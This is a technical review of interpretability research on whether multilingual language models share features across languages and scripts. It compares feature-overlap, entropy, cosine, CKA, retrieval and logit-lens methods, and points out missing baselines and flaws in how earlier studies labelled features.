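Two details of the experiment make the practical risk uncertain. A miss means the feature is inactive at the last token, so a monitor that checks every token might still detect it earlier in the sentence. The labels are also incomplete. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels described the feature's strongest examples at least partly, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the other cases, the feature must have been responding to something else in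 the English and Russian versions.

He did the check alone and could see which script each feature had missed. He also didn't check sentences on which the feature fired. If those sentences lack the labelled concept just as often, the miss rates for sentences that contain it would be about the same as the published ones.

### Why romanised text gives the opposite result

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), by contrast, conclude in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* that the models they tested process different scripts in largely separate ways. They converted FLORES+ sentences in Hindi, Russian, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters and compared the features for the original and romanised forms in two Llama and two Gemma models. The IoU was typically below 0.3, and overlap with English was close to zero.

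The main reason for the apparent conflict is the choice of features. Karne compares everything that is active on a sentence, whereas Verma and colleagues compare only features associated with particular languages. For each feature, they estimate the probability $P_k$ that it fires on a token of language $k$, rescale these probabilities to sum to 1, and compute the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k P'_k \log P'_k,$$

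where $P'_k$ is the rescaled probability. A feature that fires in only one language has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally often in 11 languages has an entropy of about 2.4. They keep features with low entropy, which removes most of those shared across many languages before the comparison begins.

The features must also fire in at least 98% of the texts in some language and on at least 10% of its tokens. A feature for floods or Olympic athletes could not pass this test. The test selects features that reliably mark a text as Hindi, for example, so it isn't surprising that many of them respond to the letters Hindi is usually written in.

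Both results could therefore be true of the same layer. Suppose the original and romanised versions of a sentence each activate 22 features. They share 18, which respond to content or punctuation. The other four in each version mark its language and script, and none of these are shared. The IoU is 18/26 = 0.69 over all features and 0 over the language-marking features.

The two studies also measure features at different token positions. Verma and colleagues count features on every token, where the change of letters has its full effect, while Karne looks mostly at a full stop, which is the same in both scripts. Counting Serbian features on every token would probably lower his score for script.

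Karne points to another difference, that Serbian Latin is a natural form of the language. Transliteration software produces Hindi or Japanese in a form that people seldom write, so romanising it makes the text unfamiliar as well as changing the script. Llama-3-8B's translation scores support this for some languages. When the input is romanised, its score for translation into English (higher is better) falls from 0.67 to 0.14 for Japanese and from 0.72 to 0.42 for Hindi.

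Russian falls only from 0.75 to 0.67, yet Verma and colleagues report that overlap is still low for Russian. They take this as evidence that the separation isn't just a failure to understand the text. This inference is reasonable for Russian but much less so for Japanese. The model can read romanised Russian fairly well, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the low overlap. The selection of language-marking features probably accounts for much of the rest.

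Training experiments show how much familiarity with a script can matter. Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026), in *One Form to Transfer Them All*, trained small models from scratch on eight languages, either in their normal scripts or romanised. They also took models trained on the normal scripts and fine-tuned them on romanised tasks. The table gives the average scores of their smallest models:

| | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | Recognising what a user wants |
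|---|---|---|
| Normal scripts throughout | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Romanised throughout | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| Trained on normal scripts, fine-tuned on romanised text | 63.5 | 45.3 |

Romanised text was the best input for models that had learned from it and the worst for models that were given it only at the end. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure feature overlap, but their results suggest that low overlap for romanised Hindi may be partly due to the model's training data.

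Repeating each feature analysis on the other dataset would separate these explanations. If the language-marking features of Latin and Cyrillic Serbian also overlap little, the choice of features explains most of the conflict. If romanised Hindi scores far below 0.73 with all active features included, the unfamiliar spelling must matter too.

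## Sorting features by language, and models trained on chosen language mixtures

A second way to measure language-independence doesn't compare a text with its translation. Researchers label each feature by the languages it fires on, then count the shared and language-specific features at each layer. Verma and colleagues selected features this way and found little overlap between scripts, largely because they kept only the features tied to particular languages.

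The result depends on how the labels are defined. Suppose a feature fires on 20% of French tokens, 12% of English, 6% of German, and 1% each of Arabic and Chinese, always with a strength of 10.

### One feature under four definitions

Deng and colleagues use the average strength of a feature. If $\mu_s^L$ is the average strength of feature $s$ on text in language $L$, and the study covers $K$ languages, the monolinguality score is

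$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I \neq L} \mu_s^I,$$

that is, the average in one language minus the average over all the others. The invented feature has an average strength of 2.0 in French, 1.2 in English, 0.6 in German and 0.1 in Arabic and Chinese. Its score is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 for French and 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 for English. There is no cutoff. Deng and colleagues rank the features for each language and treat those at the top as language-specific, so the label depends on how strongly the other features in the layer fire.

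This score barely penalises a feature for firing in a second language. With ten languages, a feature that fires equally in French and Spanish and nowhere else loses only a ninth of its score. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature is also one of the top two Spanish features. The score can't identify shared features either, because a feature for floods that fires equally in all ten languages gets 0, the same as a feature that never fires.

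In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) use the share of each language's tokens on which a feature fires, regardless of how strongly it fires. They rescale these shares to sum to 1 and compute the entropy, as Verma and colleagues do. For the invented feature, the rescaled shares are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.025 and 0.025, and the entropy is 1.18. Since $e^{1.18}$ is about 3.2, the feature is spread as widely as one that fires equally often in about 3.2 languages.

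A feature gets a label only if it passes the frequency test from Verma and colleagues' study, which requires it to fire on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in at least one language. It then gets the label of every language in which it fires at least half as often as in the language where it fires most.

A feature that belongs to one language is language-specific, and one that belongs to several is shared. The invented feature easily passes the frequency thresholds in French. Its rate in English exceeds 10%, which is half of its highest rate, but its rate in German doesn't, so it counts as shared between French and English.

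Harrasse and colleagues split text into 16-token sequences and count the sequences in which the feature fires at least once, instead of counting individual tokens. They then compute the same entropy from each language's share of the counted sequences.

If tokens are independent, the invented feature fires in 97% of French pieces, 87% of English, 63% of German and 15% of Arabic and Chinese. The entropy rises to 1.38, equivalent to 4.0 languages, although the feature hasn't changed. A longer piece gives the feature more chances to fire, which helps most in languages where it fires less often.

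In a later version of their paper, Harrasse and colleagues add a rule that a language-specific feature must fire on at least 3% of all tokens, and at least 50% of the pieces in which it fires must be in one language. The invented feature fires on 8% of tokens in a balanced sample, but only 35% of the pieces in which it fires are French. If the rule counted tokens instead of pieces, the French share would be exactly 50%.

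| Definition | Values for the invented feature | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Monolinguality score (Deng and colleagues) | 1.5 for French, 0.5 for English | French-specific if it ranks near the top |
| Token rates (Andrylie and colleagues) | French and English reach half of the highest rate | Shared by two languages |
| Entropy over pieces (Harrasse and colleagues) | 1.38 out of a possible 1.61 | No label, but fairly multilingual |
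| 3% and 50% rules (Harrasse and colleagues) | 8% of tokens, 35% of pieces in French | Not language-specific |

### What the labelled features do, and where they are

Deng and colleagues scored features on 100 parallel sentences in ten languages. In most languages, one feature scored far above the rest. These features respond to context as well as to individual words. A Spanish phrase before a French or Korean noun made the Spanish feature fire more strongly on that noun and weakened the feature for the noun's own language.

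When Deng and colleagues removed the two highest-ranked features for a language, the model predicted text in that language much less accurately, while its predictions in other languages changed little. In some layers, removing both French features together worsened French predictions by more than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. This confirms that some features mainly affect one language, but it doesn't measure how much of a layer's activity is shared across languages.

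Andrylie and colleagues counted language-specific and shared features in Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model with 16 layers, using text in 15 languages. Their dictionaries describe the output of each layer's MLP and have 131,072 features per layer, or about 2.1 million in total. They found 540 language-specific features, mostly in the middle and late layers, and 503 shared ones. Features shared by two to eight languages are also mostly in the middle and late layers, while those shared by nine to fifteen are mostly in the early and middle layers.

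The widely shared features that Andrylie and colleagues found in early layers do not necessarily contradict the results for Haiku, whose early layers were highly language-specific. Andrylie and colleagues count only dense features, and Sun and colleagues found that in early layers these often track sentence position or word class. Such features could fire in 15 languages without the early layers representing the same content in each.

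The language-specific labels are accurate enough to identify the language of a text. Andrylie and colleagues did this by counting which language's features fired most often, and came close to the accuracy of fastText, a standard language-identification tool. The descriptions of individual features are less reliable. One Thai-specific feature is described as responding to the word "Thailand", and a Korean one to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. To be on the list, each feature must fire in at least 98% of the examples in its language, but very few of those examples can be about Thailand or King Sejong.

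This is because a language model wrote each feature's description from the 40 examples on which the feature fired most strongly. Those examples can even be in a different language from the one the feature is specific to. One Turkish-specific feature also responds to verb endings in Romance languages, and a Japanese-specific one fires strongly on Bulgarian word fragments. A score based on strength could assign these features to different languages than a score based on frequency does.

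### Why a tiny count is compatible with high overlap

Only about one feature in 4,000 in Llama 3.2 1B counts as shared. This count gives every feature the same weight, while overlap depends on which features fire on a given text, so languages may share more than one four-thousandth of a layer's activity.

The frequency threshold excludes almost all features. The dictionary allows at most 32 active features per token, so an average feature fires on at most about one token in 4,100. The 10% threshold is about 400 times that rate, so it excludes features for particular topics even if all 15 languages share them.

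Two hypothetical layers illustrate what the count does not measure. In both, a text activates 32 features at its last token. Of these, 20 activate on every text in every language, and the other 12 are rare features that depend on content. A text and its translation share none of the 12 rare features in layer A and all of them in layer B.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features that pass the frequency threshold | 20 | 20 |
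| Features active on both a text and its translation | 20 | 32 |
| Translation overlap (IoU) | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated-text baseline (IoU) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Corrected score | 0 | 1.00 |

The count is 20 in both layers, or 0.015% of the dictionary, even though layer B represents all of the content in a form shared across languages and layer A represents none of it that way.

The 503 shared features that pass Andrylie and colleagues' threshold add the least to excess overlap. Each fires on at least 5% of the tokens in each of its languages, so with any-token pooling, two unrelated 40-token texts would usually share it. These features would therefore contribute much more to the unrelated-text baseline than to the excess above it.

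### Grammatical concepts in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B

Starting from a concept instead of a frequency threshold avoids this problem. Brinkmann and colleagues studied grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages, using sentences in which linguists had annotated each word. They compared Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, with Aya-23-8B, which its developers designed for those 23 languages. The procedure had four steps:

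1. Record the activations at layer 16, the middle of each model, and add them up over the tokens of a sentence.
2. For each concept and language, train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the concept from the summed activations.
3. Estimate how much each feature affects the probe's output, by multiplying the change in the feature's strength by the slope of the output, and keep the 32 most influential features.
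4. Compute the IoU of these lists for different languages.

The overlap reached about 50%, which corresponds to roughly 21 of the 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Overlap was higher for concepts that more languages express, such as number. It was mostly similar in the two models, so a model doesn't seem to need a balanced training mixture to share grammatical features across languages. Brinkmann and colleagues examined only one layer, so their results can't show where in the model sharing is greatest.

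They then removed features and tested the probes again. They called a feature multilingual if it was on the list for at least two languages. Removing all multilingual features lowered the Llama-3 probes' average performance to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of them lowered it to 64%, so a small number of widely shared features accounts for most of what the probes detect.

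That quarter came from a ranking that combined how many languages each feature serves with how strong its effect is, so some of the damage may come from removing the strongest features, whether or not they were shared. Removing equally strong features that serve only one language would show how much of the damage comes from strength alone. The experiment also tests the probes rather than the model's own predictions.

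Their closest equivalent to an unrelated-text baseline is a comparison between different grammatical concepts. Pairs of concepts shared 13.9% of their multilingual features on average. If the cross-language overlap came only from features that respond to grammar in general, different concepts should share about as many features as the same concept does in two languages. The low average is evidence against that, though some pairs shared far more, such as masculine gender and singular number (40.6%), which many languages mark with the same ending.

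However, the 13.9% can't serve as $J_0$ in the corrected score, because it is an average over features pooled across languages, while the 50% is the highest overlap between languages. A matched baseline would compare, for example, the English features for number with the French features for tense.

### Short lists can hide sharing

Keeping only the most influential features can make two languages look more different than they are. Suppose that a classifier needs only 20 features, but many more are equally useful in both languages. Small differences in the training data then decide which 20 it favours. If the choice is effectively random, the lists overlap as follows:

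| Equally useful features, all shared | Features on both top-20 lists | Approximate IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 60 | 6.7 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.11 |

Both languages use exactly the same features in every row. A low overlap between short lists is therefore weak evidence that languages rely on different features, unless each language's list stays stable when researchers retrain the classifier on other text in that language. Comparing the overlap between languages with the overlap between lists from the same language would correct for unstable rankings.

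The problem is smaller when a few features have much larger effects than the rest, because these should rank near the top of every list. Brinkmann and colleagues found that a small fraction of the features had most of the effect, followed by a long tail of weak ones. Their lists of 32 features probably include both stable entries from the top and more arbitrary ones from the tail.

### Missing baselines

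None of these classification studies includes a control equivalent to unrelated text. Deng and colleagues compare translations of the same sentences, so differences in subject matter can't explain why a feature fires more in French. This helps identify language-specific features, but it doesn't establish that a shared feature responds to the same content in each language.

The entropy scores have the same gap. A feature that fires on floods in French and on casinos in Chinese could have a high entropy, and so could one that fires on full stops. Researchers could test for this by comparing how often each feature fires on both texts in translated pairs and in mismatched pairs. A feature that fires on 10% of texts in each of two languages should fire on both texts in about 1% of mismatched pairs. If it fires on both texts in 8% of translated pairs, it must respond to something that translation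 preserves.

### Eight models with chosen amounts of English

Researchers can't use finished models such as Llama to test whether the dominance of English in the training data causes languages to share features, because that data is already fixed. Harrasse and colleagues therefore trained eight small models, each on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Four have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters and were trained on web text. The other four have 4 layers and about 69 million parameters and were trained on simple stories translated into all five languages.

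English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the training text, and the other four languages made up the rest in equal shares. In the 90% mixture, each of those four had 2.5%, or about 89 million tokens for the 12-layer model. Harrasse and colleagues used equal amounts of all five languages to train the tokenizer, which every model shared, and each model's cross-layer transcoders.

Each layer's score is the average entropy of its features, weighted by how often each feature fires. The weighting avoids the main problem with a plain count, because a feature that fires on one token in a million hardly affects the average. In the 12-layer models, entropy was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again near the output. This pattern appeared in every mixture, including the one with 90% English. Llama 3.2 1B showed the same pattern except for a jump at the last layer, which may come from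 how the transcoder was trained.

The four-layer models had similar entropy at every layer. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum size for the pattern to emerge. These models also learned from different text, so depth isn't the only possible cause.

The early layers' low entropy depends partly on which text one counts. Harrasse and colleagues computed entropy both on a large sample and on the 100 pieces of text where each feature fires most strongly, and they mainly report the top-100 version. Many first-layer features respond to a single token, and some also fire on unrelated tokens in other languages. The top-100 version leaves out most of that extra firing, which makes the early layers look more language-specific.

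Using only the top 100 pieces could also misclassify some shared features. If a feature fires on the same content in all five languages but slightly more strongly in English, its top 100 pieces may all be English, which gives an entropy of 0. This would help explain why the top-100 scores are consistently lower than those from the large sample. But both versions have the same overall shape, so the rise in the middle doesn't depend on which version is used.

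### How the output language emerges

The fall near the output seems to come partly from a few very frequent features. Harrasse and colleagues drew attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another and the predicted word. They found groups of late features that track the output language, some active on 50–100% of tokens in that language. Much of these features' information about the language comes directly from early features and from the tokens.

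Because the average weights features by how often they fire, a few frequent ones can lower it a lot. Suppose that ten features are active at each token and all have an entropy of 1.5. If two of them are replaced by features that fire only in the current language, and so have an entropy of 0, the average falls to 1.2 even though the other eight are as multilingual as before. A falling curve can therefore mean that late layers add information about the output language while still sharing the rest across languages.

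Harrasse and colleagues swapped the late features of one language for those of another. This made words in the new language more likely, but getting the right word usually took further changes. They also found fewer of these high-frequency features for the dominant language than for the others, which they interpret as a sign that English is the default output. Lindsey and colleagues concluded the same about Haiku.

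### A model that never saw English

In a later version of the paper, Harrasse and colleagues add a 12-layer model trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese. Its entropy curve rises and falls in the same way, peaking in layers 5 and 6. This model can't be translating its input into English, so English isn't necessary for a multilingual middle region to form.

The experiment provides less evidence about models that learned mostly from English. Harrasse and colleagues compare the new curve with that of an "English-dominant" model, but only 20% of that model's training text was English, the same share as each of its other languages. The 90% English model has a similar curve, so the pattern also appears when English dominates the training text. This doesn't show whether that model's middle features are neutral between languages, because features that lean towards English could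 still fire equally often on all five.

In a separate test on small models and a limited set of prompts, Harrasse and colleagues took features that contributed to a correct answer and measured how closely each feature's direction matched the output direction of the answer in the original language and in English. The two rankings were similar across layers in all four mixtures, so there was no systematic preference for English. In Haiku, by contrast, multilingual features connected more strongly to English output words.

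The wording of the main claim also changed, from a "pivot language" in an earlier version to a "shared multilingual space" in the later one. The newer term fits the evidence better. In machine translation, a pivot language is an intermediate language, such as English, through which a system translates, and these experiments are evidence against such a step. But the later version also describes the shared space as a "fundamental architectural property", which is too strong, since the four-layer models of the same general type don't show the pattern.

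### What the layer average hides

A layer can have a high average entropy and still lack a particular shared concept in one language. Harrasse and colleagues prompted their models for the opposite of "men" in different languages. In the model trained on 90% English text, the group of features linking men and women was missing for the Arabic prompt but present for most other languages. In the model trained on 50% English text, it was present for Arabic too. The two models have similar entropy curves, so a reader could not tell from the curves alone that Arabic lacked this connection in the first model.

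Part of the difficulty with Arabic comes from tokenization. Even with the balanced tokenizer, Arabic words break into an average of 1.97 tokens, compared with 1.53 for English, and 89% of the Arabic fragments have no meaning by themselves, so the early layers have to reassemble words before they can process them. The features used to predict prepositions and articles stayed mostly language-specific, even where content words had a multilingual middle stage.

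The later version also reports direct overlap between the language-specific features of different languages, but these figures are hard to accept as they stand. For each non-English language, Harrasse and colleagues give the share of its language-specific features that are also English-specific. This share is about 77% in the model whose training data is 20% English and 84% in the one with 90%. Pairs of non-English languages average 89% overlap in the 20% model. They conclude that more English training makes the languages converge on English features.

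Overlaps this high are practically impossible under the published definition. A feature is French-specific if at least half of the pieces in which it fires are French, and English-specific if at least half are English. It can be both only if exactly half are French and exactly half are English. The calculation must have differed from the definition, perhaps by using a looser threshold. Until it is clear how the overlaps were calculated, the percentages are not good evidence of convergence, though the entropy curves don't depend on them.

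### Dictionaries trained mostly on English

All of these counts describe features in a dictionary, and most of the dictionaries learned from much less varied text than the studies cover:

| Study | Text used to train the dictionaries | Languages studied |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues (Gemma) | Mainly English | 10 |
| Andrylie and colleagues (Llama) | Mainly English, German, French, Spanish and Italian | 15 |
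| Brinkmann and colleagues | Mostly English | 23 |
| Harrasse and colleagues | Equal amounts of all five languages | 5 |

Training a dictionary reduces the reconstruction error on its training text. If that text contains almost no Thai, the dictionary is unlikely to learn features that only help reconstruct Thai. Whatever the model represents only for Thai then ends up in the reconstruction error, which feature counts leave out, and the remaining features make Thai look more like English.

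The opposite can happen too. With so much English text, training may split a general feature into several narrower ones that fit English usage and don't activate on Thai. Suppose an English text and its Thai translation would each activate 30 features in a complete dictionary, with 20 in common.

| Dictionary | English features | Thai features | Shared | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 30 | 30 | 20 | 0.50 |
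| Lacks 8 features specific to Thai | 30 | 22 | 20 | 0.63 |
| Uses separate English and Thai features for 10 shared concepts | 30 | 30 | 10 | 0.20 |

The model is the same in all three rows, so an English-heavy dictionary can bias the overlap up or down. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that their dictionaries also reconstruct other languages well, which makes missing features less of a concern. The dictionaries could still split features by language, because separate English and Thai features can reconstruct the activations as accurately as one shared feature.

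Splitting would also affect counts based on frequency. Andrylie and colleagues suspect that English-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B are split more finely than those of other languages, so some fire too rarely to pass the 10% threshold. They attribute this to the large share of English in the training text of both the model and the dictionaries. Harrasse and colleagues also found fewer high-frequency features for the dominant language, even though they trained their dictionaries on equal amounts of text in each language, so the model's own training can produce at least part of the effect.

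The balanced dictionaries also make it unlikely that sharing rises in the middle layers only because dictionaries are English-heavy. They don't show how far off the published counts for Llama and Gemma are. To measure that error, researchers would have to train an English-only dictionary and a balanced one on the same model and compare the results layer by layer. The two dictionaries should have the same width and the same number of active features per token, and neither should be trained with an objective that rewards sharing between languages, as some dictionaries are.

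## Similarity measures that do not use features

Every feature count depends on a dictionary, and a dictionary trained mostly on English can make the count too high or too low. Comparing the activation vectors directly avoids this problem. It shows how similar two vectors are but not which features make them similar, and each method of comparison still needs a baseline equivalent to the unrelated text.

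### Cosine similarity

The simplest comparison is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Each text contributes one vector, usually the one at its last token or an average over all its tokens.

In many language models, the vectors in a layer all point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. Suppose two unrelated sentences have the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their second entries are opposites, but their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98, because they share the same large first entry.

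In real models, the similarity between unrelated texts can be almost this high. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models, and therefore subtracts a separate baseline for each model and layer.

Middle layers can appear language-independent because even unrelated sentences are more similar there. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026), the cosine similarity between Finnish sentences and their English translations rises quickly between layers 4 and 6, stays high, and drops sharply after layer 22. The cosine similarity between random Finnish and English sentences follows the same pattern, so only the gap between the two curves, not the rise itself, could be evidence of shared content.

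In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured that gap on 5,260 professionally translated English–Chinese sentence pairs. At each layer, they compared the sentences' last-token vectors and subtracted the average cosine similarity of mismatched pairs from that of translations. Translations scored above this baseline mainly in the middle layers. The pattern appeared in the English-dominated Llama-2 and Llama-3, the Chinese-dominated Baichuan-2 and the more balanced BLOOM. A plain difference leaves more room for a high score in layers where the baseline is low, so the corrected score might peak in different layers.

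### Subtracting the average

Another way to lower the floor is to subtract an average vector before computing the cosine, but the result depends on which average is subtracted. Suppose a layer represents each sentence as a vector with three entries, where the first is the same for every sentence, the second marks the language and the third marks the topic. An English sentence about a flood is (10, 3, 1), its French translation is (10, −3, 1), and sentences about a casino have −1 as their last entry.

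| Cosine with the English flood sentence | French translation | French casino sentence | English casino sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw vectors | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| After subtracting the average of all sentences | −0.80 | −1.00 | 0.80 |
| After subtracting each language's own average | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Subtracting the overall average removes the floor and shows that language separates these sentences more than topic does. Subtracting each language's average also removes the language difference. The resulting 1.00 means that both languages arrange their topics the same way, but not that the layer is language-independent, since language accounts for nine times as much of the variance as topic.

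*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) keeps the language averages and measures each sentence's distance from the Spanish, Portuguese and French averages. In a language-independent layer, all language versions of a sentence would be the same distance from any given average. The paper concludes that language-specific features are represented everywhere in the models.

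Text length can also raise the floor. Suppose each token's vector is the sum of a common part with squared length $c^2$ and an independent part with squared length $\sigma^2$. Averaging over $T$ tokens shrinks the independent part, so two unrelated texts have a cosine of about

$$\frac{c^2}{c^2 + \sigma^2/T}.$$

If the two parts are equally large, this is 0.50 for one token, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) criticizes cross-lingual studies, including those by Wendler and colleagues and Schut and colleagues, for ignoring this effect. But the main evidence in those two studies comes from reading vectors as words, not from averaged vectors.

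The effect can be large. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measured how similar code in various programming languages is to English text. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the languages' ranking by similarity to English almost matched their ranking by average code length, with an absolute correlation of up to 0.96.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two sets of vectors are arranged. For $n$ sentences and their translations, it works as follows:

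1. Subtract each language's average vector from that language's sentences, giving matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per sentence.
2. Multiply every English vector by every other English vector to get an $n \times n$ table of similarities, and do the same for the translations.
3. Treat the two tables as long vectors and compute their cosine.

In matrix form, this is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

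where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is high if sentences that are close together in English have translations that are close together in French.

Rotating either set of vectors does not change its table of pairwise similarities. Suppose a model stored English sentences in the first half of each vector and Chinese sentences, arranged identically, in the second half. CKA would be 1, even though the two languages would have no direction in common and the cosine of every translation pair would be 0. CKA can therefore be high even when a model represents each language completely separately.

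In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared small models that had each learned a single language and shared no parameters, vocabulary or training text. Over 36 language pairs, CKA at the last layer averaged 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 after the translations were shuffled. For individual aligned words, the corresponding averages were 0.38 and 0.03. Much of this similarity must come from what the texts describe and how languages work, since the models had no common internal format to learn.

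The shuffled pairs are the counterpart of unrelated text, and their score can be far from zero. If all $d$ entries of a vector vary equally and independently, the expression derived by Gröger and colleagues implies a chance level of roughly $d/(n+d)$ for $n$ sentences. For vectors with 4,096 entries, that is 0.98 with 100 sentences, 0.80 with 1,000 and 0.29 with 10,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the chance level by an amount that researchers have to measure.

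The shuffled score also differs between language pairs. In the middle layer of Zhou and colleagues' models, English–Tagalog scores 0.84 and English–Amharic 0.81, but their shuffled scores are 0.25 and 0.41, so the corrected scores are 0.79 and 0.68.

Some studies of a single multilingual model choose a layer by raw CKA. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) averages CKA over all language pairs on translated chemistry questions and defines the best layer as the one with the highest average. A layer could have the highest average because its chance level is highest. The permutation test described earlier would correct for this, but even a high corrected CKA doesn't guarantee that features from one language will work in another.

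### Retrieving the translation

A retrieval test asks whether a sentence is closer to its translation than to any other sentence in the other language. The unrelated texts are now competitors, so the baseline is part of the score. Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, define the score for $n$ sentences as

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left(c_{ii} > \max_{j \neq i}\{c_{ij},\, c_{ji}\}\right),$$

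where $c_{ij}$ is the cosine between sentence $i$ in one language and sentence $j$ in English, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They used 100 sentences, so each translation pair has to beat 198 mismatched pairs. By chance it would do so one time in 199, and the probability of a score of 0.05 or more is only 0.00016.

A floor that raises all cosines equally does not change the retrieval score. It does affect the raw cosine. Across 116 languages, the average cosine of translations correlated with that of mismatched pairs at 0.92 in Gemma 1 7B and 0.91 in Llama 1 7B, so languages with a high translation cosine mostly had a high floor. The retrieval score also predicted reading-comprehension results better than the raw cosine did, with correlations of 0.93 against 0.77 in Gemma and 0.84 against 0.65 in Llama.

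Retrieval is poor in the first layers and improves towards the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score averages 0.40 over all layers and languages, and 0.65 when only each language's best layer is counted. Choosing the best of 32 layers inflates the second figure very little, because chance in each layer is only 0.5%.

The score has some blind spots:

- It counts a narrow win and a wide one alike. If every translation wins at layers 10 and 20, both layers score 1 even if the margin is ten times as large at layer 20.
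- More sentences mean more competitors, so scores from 100 and 1,000 sentences aren't comparable.
- The competitors usually have other topics, so matching names or numbers may be enough to win.
- It never compares a sentence with others in its own language. In the invented layer above, the French translation wins by 0.84 to 0.82, even though the unrelated English sentence has a cosine of 0.98.

Kargaran and colleagues designed the score on the assumption that models use English as a pivot in their middle layers. A high score can't confirm that assumption, for the same reason that high feature overlap can't.

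Later work changes what the test compares. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) scores individual benchmark questions instead of a fixed set of sentences, so one can compare alignment on questions a model gets right and questions it gets wrong. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) replaces each vector with a list of which neurons are on or off, which is close to an active set. The same test would work for features if one checked whether a text's IoU with its translation is higher than its IoU with any other text. The table of all pairings used for the unrelated-text baseline already contains these values.

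### Reading middle layers as words

None of these measures can distinguish a neutral representation from hidden English. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, addresses that question more directly. A model normally multiplies its final vector by an output matrix $U$ to score every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer's vector:

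$$p^{(j)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(U h^{(j)}\right).$$

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers compare the English word's probability with that of its translation in the output language, or with $1/v$, the probability each token would have if all $v$ tokens were equally likely. Either value serves as the baseline in place of unrelated text.

Wendler and colleagues started the current debate about hidden English with this method. They gave Llama-2 prompts with one obvious next word, such as the Chinese translation of French "fleur" (flower). Their 139 Chinese words and the English equivalents were all single tokens, so they could read the probability of each word directly. For German, French and Russian, they dropped words that begin with the same token as the English equivalent, because the lens couldn't tell the two languages apart for those words.

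In the 80-layer model, neither the Chinese nor the English word had a noticeable probability in layers 1–40. English dominated in layers 41–70 and Chinese in layers 71–80. Taken alone, this looks like translation through English.

Wendler and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the vector represents concepts, with a lean towards English, because little of the vector affects the choice of word. They measured how strongly the vector lines up with the output vectors of all tokens, relative to how strongly those line up with one another. This ratio was about 20% until layer 70 and only 30% at the end. The softmax also magnifies small differences in score. If the English word's score is 3 higher than another word's, its probability is $e^3 \approx 20$ times as high, so a slight lean towards English can look as if the vector represents only English.

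Wu and colleagues extended the test to ordinary text, using 1,000 Chinese passages from Wikipedia. In Llama-3 8B, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word from just after layer 17 until layer 31. In earlier layers, neither word was more probable than uniform chance.

Their best control is Baichuan-2, which learned mostly from Chinese. When it processes English text, its middle layers are closer to Chinese words. The middle layers therefore lean toward the main training language, whether or not that is English. BLOOM had no clearly dominant language in its middle layers, but translations still had excess cosine similarity there.

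The result for BLOOM may partly reflect a failure of the method. The output matrix is trained only on the last layer's output, and earlier layers need not use the same coordinates. *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Shani and Basirat, 2025) cites evidence that the logit lens doesn't work well on BLOOM and often returns the input token. Wu and colleagues mostly found symbols without a clear meaning when they inspected BLOOM's middle layers.

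Schut and colleagues applied the lens to 720 generated sentences per model and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared among the decoded tokens. For Mandarin, it did for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the model with the most training languages. They marked words with the same spelling in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch, because these can't show which language the model used. This problem doesn't affect the Mandarin results because Mandarin uses a different script.

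A control for chance matches would make these percentages easier to interpret. The decoded tokens come from many layers, so a common English word could appear among them for other reasons. A control similar to the unrelated-text baseline would count how often the English translation of a word from another sentence appears.

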